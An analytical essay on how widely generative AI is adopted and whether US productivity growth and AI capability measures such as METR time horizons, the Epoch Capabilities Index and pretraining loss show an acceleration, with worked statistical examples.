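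Cost probably explains some of generative AI's lead, especially at home. Bick and colleagues point out that a computer was expensive and the internet required a modem and a contract, whereas anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT for free. The adoption is still real, but trying a free product is a weaker sign of how much people value it.

It is too early to apply Van den Bulte's measure to generative AI, because no one knows its ceiling, the share of adults who will eventually use it. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the share of adults using it rose 10 points in a year to 54.6%. The share rose another 6 points by August 2026. An S-curve through these three readings has a ceiling of 67% and takes 5.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. If the last reading were three points higher, the ceiling would be 92% and the time 10 years.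 Generative AI would be spreading faster than a typical household product of 1980 in the first case, but more slowly in the second.

Three points is well within the range of recent swings. Using the same tracker, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that use at work had risen from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it was back to 40.5%. With random samples of about 3,000 workers, chance would rarely move the share by more than 2.5 points between two surveys, so the drop may also reflect a change in who answered. Whether use at work appears to have grown rapidly or not at all therefore depends on whether the 2026 data end in May or August. Use outside work looks steadier, rising every quarter from 45.9% in mid-2025 to 54.8% in mid-2026 in Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption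 Rate Outside of Work*.

Companies' user counts give a rough idea of worldwide use. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users, according to Bick and colleagues. That was about 4% of the world's population, far below the American share.

### From users to hours and firms

A person can count as a user of generative AI without having paid for it or used it often, whereas a household that had a radio in 1930 had usually paid for it and probably used it often.

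*New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of American adults have tried generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 49% had ever used a chatbot, and PNC Bank card data in which about 2% of households paid for a subscription. *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (WICPA, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which half of workers used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily.

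| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI (Wham) | 75% |
| Adults under 65 who use it (Harvard University) | 60.8% |
| Adults who have ever used a chatbot (Illingworth) | 49% |
| Workers who use it for their job (Harvard University) | 40.5% |
| Adults who use it daily (Wham) | 30% |
| Workers who use AI daily at work (WICPA) | 13% |
| Working hours in which people use it (Harvard University) | 5.3% |
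| Households that pay for it (Illingworth) | about 2% |

All of these figures come from surveys or records published in 2026. Any of the first four could produce a very steep curve on a chart. On the last measure, which is closest to buying a radio or television, generative AI has not yet reached the 10% level from which many measures of adoption speed start counting. That standard would be too strict for a product with a good free version, but it shows how much the familiar comparison with older technologies depends on counting free use.

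Hours of use are a better measure of how much work has changed than the number of users. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI for between 1% and 5% of all work hours. Later estimates were 6.3% in May 2026 and 5.3% in August, so the share has probably risen since 2024, though by an uncertain amount. If the 40.5% of workers who use it work average hours, the August estimate means they use it for about 13% of their working time, or about five hours of a 40-hour week.

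Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the main tasks in their occupation they did with the help of AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40%. At least half of workers use it for fewer than 3% of individual tasks. People who do almost the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI, so lack of access can't be the only thing limiting its use.

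The figures for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put the share of US firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025. In a survey of executives described by TechInformed, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 88% of firms had adopted AI, but large corporations made up much of that sample.

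These numbers can all be roughly right because most firms are small and large firms adopt more often. For example, a town might have one company of 910 workers and nine shops with ten workers each. If only the company uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers work at a firm that has. If 40% of the company's workers use AI themselves, 36% of the town's workers do.

A change in a survey question can also look like a change in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began to ask about use in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Treating the answers before and after that date as one series overstates the growth. Adoption was nevertheless growing before the change, and Allen reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

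Payments are less open to interpretation. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses in data from Ramp, which issues company payment cards, were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers may be more interested in technology than most firms are. A company also counts as paying even if only one employee has a subscription, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

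### What a shorter wait does to growth

Faster adoption can raise productivity growth without any increase in invention, but only for a time. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country with an adoption lag of 40 years is about as productive as the best technology available 40 years earlier would allow. If the lag stays the same, productivity grows as fast as the technology improves, however long the lag is.

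Suppose the best available technology improves by 2% a year, and a country's lag in adopting it falls from 40 years to 20 over a 50-year period. The country adopts 70 years' worth of new technology in that time, so its productivity grows by about 2.8% a year. Once the lag stops falling, growth returns to 2%. Productivity is then 49% higher than if the lag had stayed at 40 years, even though the best available technology improved by 2% a year throughout.

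A lag can't fall below zero, so this kind of acceleration has to end. The lag is already only a few years for the newest digital technologies. Intensity of use has much more room to rise. Among American adults under 65, 60.8% use generative AI, but people use it in only 5.3% of working hours, a share that could double several times.

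## How long an acceleration takes to show

If US productivity growth rose by one percentage point tomorrow and stayed there, confirming the rise from official statistics would probably take more than a decade. Growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Recessions and recoveries can distort it for several years at a time, and statisticians keep revising their figures long after publishing them. These problems are worst for the most recent years, where people look for the effects of AI.

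### Years needed to detect a rise

Suppose productivity growth has long averaged a known rate and then rises by δ percentage points. An analyst averages growth over the *n* years since the rise and tests whether the result is too high to be luck. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, the standard error of the average is σ/√*n*. To be significant at the 5% level, the average must exceed the old rate by at least 1.96 standard errors.

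A true rise of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since luck is as likely to pull the average down as to push it up. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the rise must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ has to equal (1.96 + 0.84)·σ/√*n*, and solving for the number of years gives

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)·σ/δ)²

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) lists yearly growth in US nonfarm output per hour for 1990–2003. The standard deviation of those growth rates is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with Philippon's figure of 1.5 for postwar TFP.

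| True rise in yearly growth | Years needed if σ = 1.3 | Years needed if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 53 | 71 |
| 1 point | 13 | 18 |
| 2 points | 3 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 2 |

A rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. With σ at 1.5, an analyst would detect a real 1-point rise only about 21% of the time after three years, and about half the time after nine. Failing to find an acceleration after three years is therefore very weak evidence that none has begun.

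Quarterly data don't shorten the wait much. They provide four times as many observations, but if quarters are independent, the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth is about twice that of yearly growth, and the two effects cancel out.

The formula underestimates the wait in several ways. It treats the old growth rate as known, but analysts have to estimate it, and a short baseline limits what they can ever detect. If the baseline is the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 and σ is 1.5, the baseline average has a standard error of 0.43 points, so a test for a 1-point rise would never reach 80% power, however many later years of data the analyst had. The formula also assumes that good and bad years come independently. If a fifth of each year's deviation carried over into the next, the wait would be about 50% longer, although quick rebounds after slumps would shorten it. A gradual rise takes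 longer to show than a sudden one, and an analyst who searches the data for the starting date needs a stricter test.

The formula's short waits for large rises are the least trustworthy. Data available in January 2004 showed output per hour growing by an average of 4.5% a year in 2002 and 2003, about 3 points faster than in the slow years before 1995. By the formula, two years of such growth would nearly be enough to establish a 3-point acceleration, but the computer boom was about to end.

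### Business cycles and revisions

A recession can raise measured productivity as well as lower it. In 2020 American businesses laid off less skilled workers first. A BLS index of workforce skills rose 2.8% that year and fell 0.8% in 2021, when the economy reopened. The 2020 rise added roughly 1.5 points to labor productivity growth without making any individual worker more productive.

Gordon's remedy is to compare years with similar unemployment. This is harder to do with recent data, because nobody knows what stage of the business cycle the latest year belongs to until the cycle is over. The BLS still treats the period since the end of 2019 as a single unfinished cycle.

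The figures also change after publication. These are the BLS's first and latest estimates of growth in nonfarm output per hour, as annual rates in percent:

| | First estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

In June the BLS cut its estimate of productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. The August edition of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* put it back to 0.8%, and the November edition raised it to 1.4%. The third-quarter estimate went up in December after the government raised its figure for GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so a 0.3% change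 in the level of output moves it by more than a percentage point.

Revisions also change averages over several years, though by less. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but did not change its estimates of output. Together with the new fourth-quarter figure, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The average for the previous business cycle was 1.5%, so the apparent acceleration grew from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, largely because of the revision to hours.

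The recount may itself be wrong. The economist Martin Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, points out that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS. The bureau corrects those headcounts using state unemployment insurance records, which leave these workers out. If they were still on the job, the correction made estimated hours too low and productivity too high. Fleming thinks this effect may have grown in 2024 and 2025, but he doesn't estimate its size.

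### The 1990s revival as it looked at the time

Economists now date the revival of American productivity growth to the mid-1990s. But in January 1997, the published figures showed growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, both below the average of the previous twenty years. The economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% that year, in line with the average since the early 1970s.

Edge and colleagues reconstructed what economists could see each January. The fourth quarter was not yet available then, so they assumed it had matched the first three. Their figures for growth in output per hour, in percent, are:

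| Growth in | First available figure | January 2000 | January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | | 2.8 |

Average growth for 1996–98 was 1.6% in the first available figures and 2.5% in those of January 2000. Someone who saw no acceleration in early 1998 was reading the statistics correctly, because they did not yet contain most of the evidence for it. Revisions could also lower the estimates. Growth in 2000 was first estimated at 4.4%, but three years later the estimate was 2.8%.

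Part of the change between 1999 and 2000 came from new methods in the national accounts. These raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year in 1987–94 but by only 0.2 points in 1995–98. On their own, they would have raised measured productivity growth in both periods but reduced its acceleration.

Forecasters mostly waited for the revised figures. Their estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, hardly moved until 1999 and then jumped:

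| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Gordon also raised his estimate of trend growth, from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. His 2000 estimate was still below the growth recorded for 1996–99, because he attributed part of that surge to a temporary cyclical boom.

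Economists therefore took four or five years to accept the acceleration. They had been about as slow to accept the slowdown of the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

Edge and colleagues, whose study the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published in 2007, found that a very simple rule comes close to reproducing these forecasts:

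new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The rule is a version of the Kalman filter, a method for separating a slowly changing quantity from noise. A forecaster who follows it moves their estimate about a ninth of the way toward each new figure. After a permanent rise in growth, the estimate would on average cover half the distance to the new rate in just under six years and 80% of it in about 13.

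Forecasts jumped in 2000 more suddenly than a rule that adjusts this slowly would suggest, partly because the data for earlier years had been revised. Applied to the data available each January, the rule gives a trend of 1.0% in 1997, 1.4% in 1999 and 1.9% in 2000. Applied to the revised data of 2004, it gives a gradual rise over the same years, from 1.7% to 1.8% to 1.9%.

The rule describes how forecasters behaved, which may not be how they should have. The right weight on new data is very uncertain. One of the estimates Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% range that includes zero, and a forecaster using a weight of zero would ignore new data.

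Waiting for more evidence risks recognizing an acceleration only as it ends. The professional forecasters' average peaked at 2.6% in early 2004, the year that Byrne and colleagues, among others, now give as the end of the boom. Within a few years, opinion had swung from pessimism to talk of permanently faster growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* concludes that the long-run rate changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

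### The odds of a high-growth regime

A yes-or-no test discards information, since growth just short of the threshold is still some evidence of an acceleration. A regime-switching model instead gives the probability that the economy is in a state of high productivity growth. It assumes that the economy is always in one of a few states, here high and low growth, and tends to stay in the same state for years. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model estimates the probability of each state from how well that state explains the data.

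Suppose growth averages 3% a year in the high state and 1.5% in the low one, σ is 1.5, and an analyst begins by giving the high state a 20% chance. A year of 3% growth is 1.65 times as likely in the high state as in the low one, which raises its probability to 29%. A second such year raises it to 40% and a third to 53%. A year of 1.5% growth would undo one of these steps. (A full model also allows for the chance that the state changes from one period to the next.)

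In May 2026, the San Francisco Fed published results from such a model, using data through the end of 2025. The estimated probability of a high-growth regime was about 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

The bank's economists then asked what the same model would have shown during the last boom. With data through 2025, the model clearly identifies the late 1990s as a period of high growth, but that result relies partly on data from later years. When the economists ended the data in 1997, both probabilities were rising and labor productivity gave the stronger signal, but neither measure was conclusive. Even this test overstates how well the model would have performed at the time, because it uses revised figures. A forecaster in January 1997 would have used 0.7% for growth in 1996, while the revised figure is 2.5%.

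The San Francisco Fed sees the resemblance to the 1990s as a reason for cautious optimism. But one boom that began with mixed signals can't show how often similar signals were not followed by a boom. The comparison is better evidence that a 57% probability is compatible with a boom than that a boom is under way.

### Why output per hour and TFP give different answers

The two probabilities differ mainly because of capital deepening. Heavy spending on data centers and software raises output per hour but does not, by itself, raise TFP. The same gap opened in about mid-1996, when labor productivity began to pull ahead of TFP, and high TFP growth followed. That may not happen this time, although the J-curve is one reason it might happen late.

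More recent figures show a wider gap. In the San Francisco Fed's data, output per hour in the business sector grew about 2.0% over the four quarters to mid-2026. That growth breaks down as follows:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and machines | 1.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Labor productivity | 2.0 |

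By this estimate, the largest contribution came from using existing workers and machines more intensively, and that intensity can't keep rising for long. Capital deepening can continue as long as businesses keep investing at a high rate.

The adjusted TFP figure is too noisy to be strong evidence by itself. It grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025, then shrank at annual rates of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and technology doesn't reverse that quickly. Any error in estimated utilization growth also causes an equal and opposite error in adjusted TFP growth, so if utilization grew by 1 point instead of the estimated 1.5, adjusted TFP rose slightly. These estimates date from August, before the government's yearly revision of the national accounts in September.

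Annual data are steadier, but the BLS figure of 0.8% TFP growth in 2025 is far too close to the 2007–19 average for a single year to show a difference.

### The American record to late 2026

Output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to the BLS. The September revision had added 0.2 points to each of the 2024 and 2025 figures. Output per hour then grew at annual rates of 1.4%, 2.1% and 4.9% in the first three quarters of 2026.

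The change from a year earlier is more informative than the last of these rates, which attracted attention. In November the BLS reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, and in December it revised the figure to 2.4%. Productivity growth over the latest year was therefore close to the 2025 rate and slower than in 2024. It has not risen steadily as more people have started to use AI.

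In the November figures, growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, which is still above the previous cycle's 1.5% but only equal to the average since 1947.

The result also depends on the starting date. The table shows average growth from three starting points to the third quarter of 2026, calculated from the BLS's November index. The last column shows how many standard errors each average is above 1.5%, assuming σ is 1.3 and treating the old rate as known.

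| Start | Growth, percent a year | Standard errors above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2022 average | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2023 average | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The December revision would raise the growth rates by about 0.1 points at most.

The year 2022 is a fairer starting point than its slump in output per hour suggests. Output per hour fell 1.5% that year in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, but some of the fall was a return to normal after layoffs of less skilled workers had pushed it up in 2020. The average for 2022 was within 1% of what it would have been if output per hour had grown 1.5% a year since the end of 2019. By the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was about 5% above that path.

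An analyst who starts in 2021 gets nearly the opposite result, because productivity was unusually high that year. In Fleming's figures, productivity grew only 1.4% a year from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, slightly slower than in the previous cycle. In the same data, it grew 2.1% a year when measured from the end of 2019.

*U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports productivity growth of 2.7% a year since the beginning of 2023. Batten chose that start date because growth began to accelerate then, so it has the same weakness as any date picked by eye.

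Fleming avoids choosing a start date by fitting a smooth trend to the whole series. His trend reached 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026, up from less than 2% in 2009–19, and he thinks the case for a revival has grown stronger. The value of this kind of trend at a past date depends on data from the years before and after it. The latest quarter has no later data, so new data can change the most recent part of the trend a great deal.

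The pickup is also concentrated in a fairly small group of industries, according to a Kansas City Fed analysis, which finds that AI adoption explains only a small share of it. The gains may spread, as they did in the early years of information technology, but a rise that depends on a few industries is easier to reverse.

None of the three averages in the table reaches the 1.96 standard errors that a 5% test requires. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because a real 1-point rise would fail the same test about two times in three after four years. If growth rose by a point in 2022 and stays at the higher rate, an analyst who had picked that date in advance would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by about 2035.

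## Is AI itself improving faster

Official productivity statistics might not confirm even a one-point rise in growth until 2035. Tests of AI models could reveal an acceleration much sooner, because developers release new models every few weeks. Most of the main measures show AI improving faster than it did in 2023, but they give different dates and sizes for the speedup. The answer again depends on the scale, dates and models researchers choose.

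### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

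METR then plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. A straight line means a constant doubling time, so if progress were accelerating, the doubling time would shrink.

The result depends on the first model in the line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published METR's original estimates for models up to November 2025. These are the doubling times from fitting a line to the records in that list, with a different starting point each time:

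| First model included | Released | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 188 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 172 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 152 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 140 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 164 |

Dropping the oldest models makes progress look faster, but fitting the trend only from o3 onward makes it look slower again. That second estimate uses only six models, and excluding the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, would lengthen the doubling time from 164 days to about 260.

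Comparing two periods is also unreliable, because the result depends on which periods are chosen. The horizon doubled every 173 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 171 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so growth hardly changed. But if the comparison starts at GPT-4 and splits at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the doubling time falls from 258 days to 132. Both comparisons have a weak baseline. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, with a range that reaches almost to zero, and the period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted 15 months.

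METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024 on the same tasks, shorter than any in the table. This may be partly because of which models count as records. A window starting in 2024 counts three weak models from early that year as records, although GPT-4 Turbo had already done better in November 2023. Adding those three to the line that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortens its doubling time from 140 days to 124. METR also skips some releases because it has limited capacity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so a gap between records may be due to untested models rather than slower progress.

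The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The revised estimates alone raised yearly growth since 2024 from about tenfold to 17-fold. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

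By then the strongest models were completing most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the same tasks. The central estimates imply a doubling time of about 62 days, but the range for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from a doubling time of 20 days to no growth.

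In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is not by itself acceleration. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

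Test results can also overstate how much useful work AI does. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automatic test. Excluding the rejected changes lowers the estimate of useful capability, but it affects the growth rate only if the rejected share changes over time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests cover too narrow a range of difficulty to track models for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many tests into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the scoring of school exams that have both easy and hard questions. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI uses

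chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If two tests share enough models, their questions can go on the same scale even when no model has taken every test.

The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these numbers are arbitrary, a percentage growth rate would be meaningless, so acceleration here means gaining more points per year than before. This requires treating a point near 155 as the same amount of progress as a point near 125. If a point near 155 represented less than half as much progress, the speedup Epoch AI reports would disappear.

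Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come anytime from March 2023 to August 2024. The same kind of analysis found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI searched for the best-fitting break date, so the stricter Andrews threshold applies. The break improves the fit by about 9.2 on that scale, just short of the 9.32 required. The comparison is rough because there are only 17 record-setting models and Andrews derived his threshold for a somewhat different kind of break.

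Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers stronger evidence because it judges curves by how well they predict later models. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked their errors over the next six months. Three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second two to three times as steep. Developers train reasoning models, largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering.

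The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of work. It is also of limited use for forecasting, because several curves that bend upward at quite different rates fitted the data almost as well.

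In an update with data to September 2026, the slopes are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The slope for other models is lower than the 8.3 points in the first analysis partly because the line now starts at GPT-4, in March 2023, and leaves out the weaker models of 2022. Starting the line there raises the speedup from 1.9 times to 2.2.

The index shows little sign of a second speedup. In the updated scores, the record rose at 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025 and at 14.9 from then until June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. No model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score by September 1. Extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 11.7 points a year, though one strong release could raise it again.

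#### One frontier or several companies

The record can also speed up because a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice.

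This matters for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had access to unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range: 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily test that explanation against nostalgebraist's.

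*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways, including one with only public models and one with only the largest models of each period. The data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out.

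### Pretraining loss

Test scores depend on the questions, so some researchers prefer a measure from an earlier stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If p is always one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

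*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued for tracking progress this way and published the loss of the company's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis of these figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the data best. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

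Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should have slowed instead. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows a power law, declining predictably as developers increase computing power, model size and data. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 10%. Starting from 1, the loss falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each drop is smaller than the last. If computing power had been quadrupling every year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast, so more computing power can't be the whole explanation.

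Alternatively, the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had saved up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

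The size of the apparent speed-up depends on the dates chosen. Nine months at the faster rate would lower the loss by about 0.12, and the two years before that, at the slower rate, would lower it by about 0.04. Averaged over the whole period, the loss would fall by roughly 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate instead of seven times. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Several more models with equally large improvements would count against this explanation.

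The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

#### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing limits on AI development on it. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and provides much of a model's capability. It is also easy to game, and a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. The first two objections also apply to using loss as evidence of acceleration.

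Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 6 points a year, that gap would be more than three years of progress.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the measure, in which a company builds an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token with a Z in it. Less obvious changes to the data or the tokens could also move the measure, even if nobody meant to cheat. Pachocki acknowledges some of these problems, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low loss can go. If loss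 is close to its floor, even a small drop could be a large advance.

Loss and the capability indexes show speedups at different times. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and has risen steadily since. Loss didn't begin to fall quickly until 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Until someone tests this hypothesis, it is better to treat the two speedups as separate events than as confirmation of each other.

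### When a test is nearly full

A test with a maximum score eventually stops measuring progress. One example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Tier 4 was released in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The top score rose by more than 90 percentage points in 14 months but can rise by at most 2.4 in the next 14, so progress on this test will appear to slow sharply however fast AI improves.

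The rise before that can mislead too. Suppose a model's ability θ increases by exactly one unit each year, and every question has a = 1 and b = 0 in Epoch AI's formula:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score, percent | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
| Gain, points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

The scores seem to show progress speeding up and then slowing down, although ability rose at the same rate throughout. Converting scores back to ability removes this distortion in the middle of the range but not near the top. A score of 97.6% means one wrong answer in 42. A second wrong answer would lower the estimated ability by 0.7 units, and a perfect score would make it infinite.

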